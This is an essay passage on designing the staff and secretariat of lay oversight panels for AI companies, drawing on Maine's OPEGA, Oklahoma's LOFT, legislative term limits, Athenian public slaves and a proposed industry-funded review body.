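Legislators may also not be the main users of such an office. When Oklahoma passed its law, *LOFT may be used more by watchdogs than lawmakers* (Carter, 2019) reported that officials in states with similar offices thought outside groups often made better use of the findings than politicians did. A think tank in New Mexico said it constantly cited the legislature's analysts because the analysts could force agencies to release data.

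North Dakota's legislature is adding staff before term limits remove its experienced members. Voters approved eight-year limits for each chamber in 2022, and the first large departures are due in 2028. Garty, Oban and Mitchell (2026), in *Impact of Term Limits Study Report*, write that the legislature has approved 25 more staff in each of two successive two-year budgets. Drawing on interviews and other states' experience, they forecast that influence will shift towards staff and outside groups. The timing will allow a comparison with California, which cut its staff and limited its members' terms together.

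### Does power move to the staff?

*The impact of term limits on legislative program evaluation* (Mohan and Stutzman, 1999) predicted that evaluation offices could become a source of institutional memory for legislatures with term limits. The objection is that whoever holds the memory also holds power. Senior staff in California's legislature gained influence as members became less experienced, and the secretary in Ostbelgien shortlisted the experts whom assemblies heard. Some legislatures make new members depend on staff from the first day. Colorado has paired each new legislator with a veteran staff member, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006).

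Maine's experience is more mixed, because staff shaped the timetable but members still got information they wanted. In May 2025 OPEGA's staff proposed delaying a scheduled evaluation of a tax credit for people repaying student loans until at least 2027, when more data would be available. The committee agreed, but told the staff to report what they could in the meantime. In September the staff reported that claims under the credit and its predecessor had risen from about $15 million in 2016 to $60 million in 2024.

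Members have less control over the evidence. Maine Legislature's *Legislative Oversight of Government Agencies and Programs*, as it stood in January 2025, makes OPEGA's working papers confidential. The director may show them to the agency under review, but the law makes no similar exception for the committee that ordered the review. Legislators therefore vote on a report without seeing the interviews and drafts behind it. Citizen Portal's *House narrowly approves expanded oversight access to OPEGA working papers*, a machine-written summary, describes a vote in Maine's House to let the committee see the papers in exceptional cases, after training by OPEGA.

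There are good reasons for the secrecy. The director can promise in writing to protect the identity of someone who supplies information, and an AI company's employees might need such a promise before they would speak to a panel. But the secrecy also makes the staff hard to check. A panel could choose two or three of its members by lot for each report and let them read the papers under a duty of secrecy.

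A secretariat that gains influence is still a different kind of insider from a company's policy team. A failed safety test may prevent the company from launching a product, but the secretariat loses nothing. Staff do have their own interests, such as a secure budget, a manageable workload and perhaps a future job at the company. Because they stay while panel members keep leaving, they are also easier for a company to cultivate.

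### Athens and its clerks

Athenians chose most magistrates by lot for a single year, and the magistrates relied on public slaves who stayed much longer. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, a public slave kept the tablets that listed payments owed to the city. On the day a payment fell due, he gave the relevant tablets to the magistrates who received the money, and they wiped off the debt in front of the Council. The slave could not close an account alone, and the other tablets stayed in storage so that nobody could erase them early.

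Free men also worked as under-secretaries, and a law barred them from serving the same office twice. We know of the rule from a speech that Lysias wrote in 399 BC for the prosecution of Nicomachus, whom the city had told to write up its laws within four months. According to the speech, he took six years and added and deleted laws for pay. The defence speech is lost and the verdict is unknown, so Nicomachus may have been innocent, but the case shows that Athenians recognised the power of whoever controlled the text of the laws.

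The rule on under-secretaries did not limit how long public slaves could serve. Athenians controlled them by violence and by denying them political rights. A law of 375/4 BC set a penalty of fifty lashes for the market's coin tester, a slave, if he neglected his work. In *Democracy's Slaves*, the historian Paulin Ismard argues that giving expert work to slaves kept expertise from becoming a source of political power. A modern panel can't and shouldn't copy that arrangement, but it could separate expertise from authority by barring staff from voting, speaking for the panel or deciding alone that a company has kept a promise. The Athenian evidence supports this idea only weakly, because we know more about the rules than about their results.

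### Who hires the staff, and who pays them

Rules on hiring and dismissal help protect staff who ask awkward questions from being replaced. In Maine, a council of legislative leaders appoints OPEGA's director for a renewable five-year term and can dismiss the director early only for cause and with eight votes. The oversight committee directs the work and writes an assessment before any reappointment. On a lay panel with one-year terms, five successive groups would work with the same director, and at most one of them would have helped choose that person. A yearly assessment would give each group some say.

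OPEGA's opponents targeted its funding instead. The Bangor Daily News reported that the legislature removed the funding in the autumn of 2002, the same year it authorised the office. When the panel that would set up the office was finally complete in 2004, five of its members were due to leave by December because of term limits or their own plans. OPEGA opened in January 2005. Bangor Daily News' *Neutering the Watch Dog* reports that a 2008 budget bill would have abolished it. The office survived, but Maine Policy Institute's *OPEGA to remain in place for now* describes an accompanying order to develop performance standards for it, which the think tank saw as a slower way to weaken it. Protecting a director from dismissal doesn't help much if the legislature can close the office.

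Company funding doesn't protect a panel any better. Schuett and colleagues recount that Google shut down an outside AI council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon later set up a new board to advise on a limited number of products.

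A levy on the whole industry would stop any one company from cutting off a panel's funds. Rosenbacke and colleagues include one in their October 2026 term sheet for an independent body of five to seven experts. The body would ask AI companies and investors who inside and outside them can stop a dangerous decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. It would judge whether each answer contained a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that somebody had used or tested, or an admission that nobody had.

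| | Maine's OPEGA | Oklahoma's LOFT | Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its leaders | Legislative leaders appoint the director | A committee of 14 legislators hires the director | Members choose a chair; no rule on who appoints the members |
| Who pays | The legislature | The legislature, with its leaders' approval | AI companies and investors, through a common fund |
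| Confidential records | Agencies must provide them | Agencies must provide them | No right to them |
| What it publishes | Reports, with the agency's comments | Reports | Every answer and judgement, with the company's response |

No contributor could supply more than 20% of the fund, so the fund would need at least five contributors. If five paid equally and one withdrew, the other four would each be supplying 25%, which is above the cap. With six equal contributors, one could leave without breaking the cap. The cap would also do little if companies acted together, since the leading developers may all dislike the same finding. Two years of funding, committed before the first judgement, would give the body some protection.

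Members would serve three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. No company or fund that the panel judges would have a seat. These rules protect members well from dismissal by the industry, but Rosenbacke and colleagues don't stagger the terms, so all the members could leave at once. They also don't mention staff. A panel of five to seven people would probably need staff to help judge answers from many organisations and update the results every six months, and those staff would draft the judgements.

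Another rule would dissolve the body after two years if no company or fund had taken part. This would keep it from continuing without a purpose, but would also let companies end it by ignoring it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract binds only those who sign and that lasting oversight needs legislation. They offer their historical examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the design would work. They also disclose that three of them develop tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Maine's history supports their concern about money, but the term sheet's remedy is untested.

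### Fixed terms, later jobs and a second opinion

Fixed terms for staff guard against a director becoming indispensable, but they would also remove the memory that the secretariat exists to provide. It therefore makes sense to limit the director's term and keep the record-keepers longer. The closest evidence comes from auditing, where replacing the lead partner is much less disruptive than replacing the whole firm. Maine's five-year term is renewable, which might encourage a director to avoid offending the people who decide on renewal. Italian auditors were strictest in the years when they were not eligible for reappointment, which is a reason to prefer a single term of perhaps six or seven years. But nobody seems to have compared these arrangements for panel staff.

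Limits on moving between the secretariat and AI companies would guard against staff going easy on a former or future employer. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose a supervisor inside each company, recommend a cooling-off period before staff can move between the supervisor's team and the company's payroll. They concede that people able to do the work have often worked for an AI company or will later. A ban is especially harmful in this field because knowledge dates quickly. If half of what someone knows goes out of date every year, only a quarter is still current after two years away. Many good candidates would also refuse the job unless the secretariat paid them during the wait. The case for the limits is reasonable, but it rests on argument rather than evidence, and a long ban could leave a panel with staff who know too little to question the company.

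The panel could also get a second source of advice, in case its own staff are wrong or choose experts who all agree. Michigan's redistricting commissioners had no such source when their lawyer was wrong. Maine's law lets the committee ask the State Auditor to do part of a review, or have OPEGA hire a qualified auditor if the State Auditor can't do it in time. A lay panel could give its members a small budget to consult an expert they choose, without the secretariat's approval. Such a budget would have helped in Michigan only if the commissioners had used it, and newcomers may not know whom to call. A list of critics the secretariat had rejected would be a good place to start.

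### Published records and a right to documents

Publishing the secretariat's records limits its power by letting others check them. In Maine, OPEGA's director releases each report to the committee and the public at the same time. Legislators may decline to endorse it but can't suppress it, and staff can't give the committee a private version. The agency under review has 15 days to comment on a draft, and OPEGA must print comments that arrive on time. Late comments can't delay the report. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose printing a company's response beside each judgement, but they set no deadline, so a company could use its response to delay publication.

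Some evidence supports publication. A Sonoma County grand jury could identify a four-year-old broken promise because the original recommendation was public, and New Mexico's think tank relied on published analysis. But neither case shows whether publication changes how a secretariat's staff behave.

A legal right to documents has the strongest evidence, because overseers with experience as different as that of Oakland's long-serving commissioners and New York City's expert task force have failed for lack of information. Both state offices have such a right. LOFT's *Authorizing Statutes* quotes a law that requires Oklahoma's agencies to supply any records LOFT considers necessary, including confidential ones, and lets LOFT's oversight committee issue subpoenas.

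These laws mainly cover public bodies, but Maine's also lets OPEGA examine any state contractor that receives public money, if the committee approves. A similar law could cover an AI company that sells to government, at least for the work that taxpayers pay for. A panel would need separate legislation to examine a model that the company was still developing privately.

Even in Maine, OPEGA can read confidential files but can't freely publish what it finds. Before it opens them, it must explain in writing why it needs them and discuss with the agency how to protect them, and it may have to read them without taking copies. It can disclose confidential information only as the law allows and with the agreement of the body that supplied it. METR was similarly limited, since it could read Anthropic's data but had to accept the company's redactions. OPEGA's staff therefore learn things they can't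 pass on, and the panel has to trust their summary.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule for records of companies' decisions that offers a partial answer. A company could keep a record's content secret but would have to disclose that the record exists, why it is being withheld and for how long. A secretariat could follow the same rule for its own files. A new panel member would then see that a file on a failed test existed, why it was withheld and until when, and could ask for it by name.
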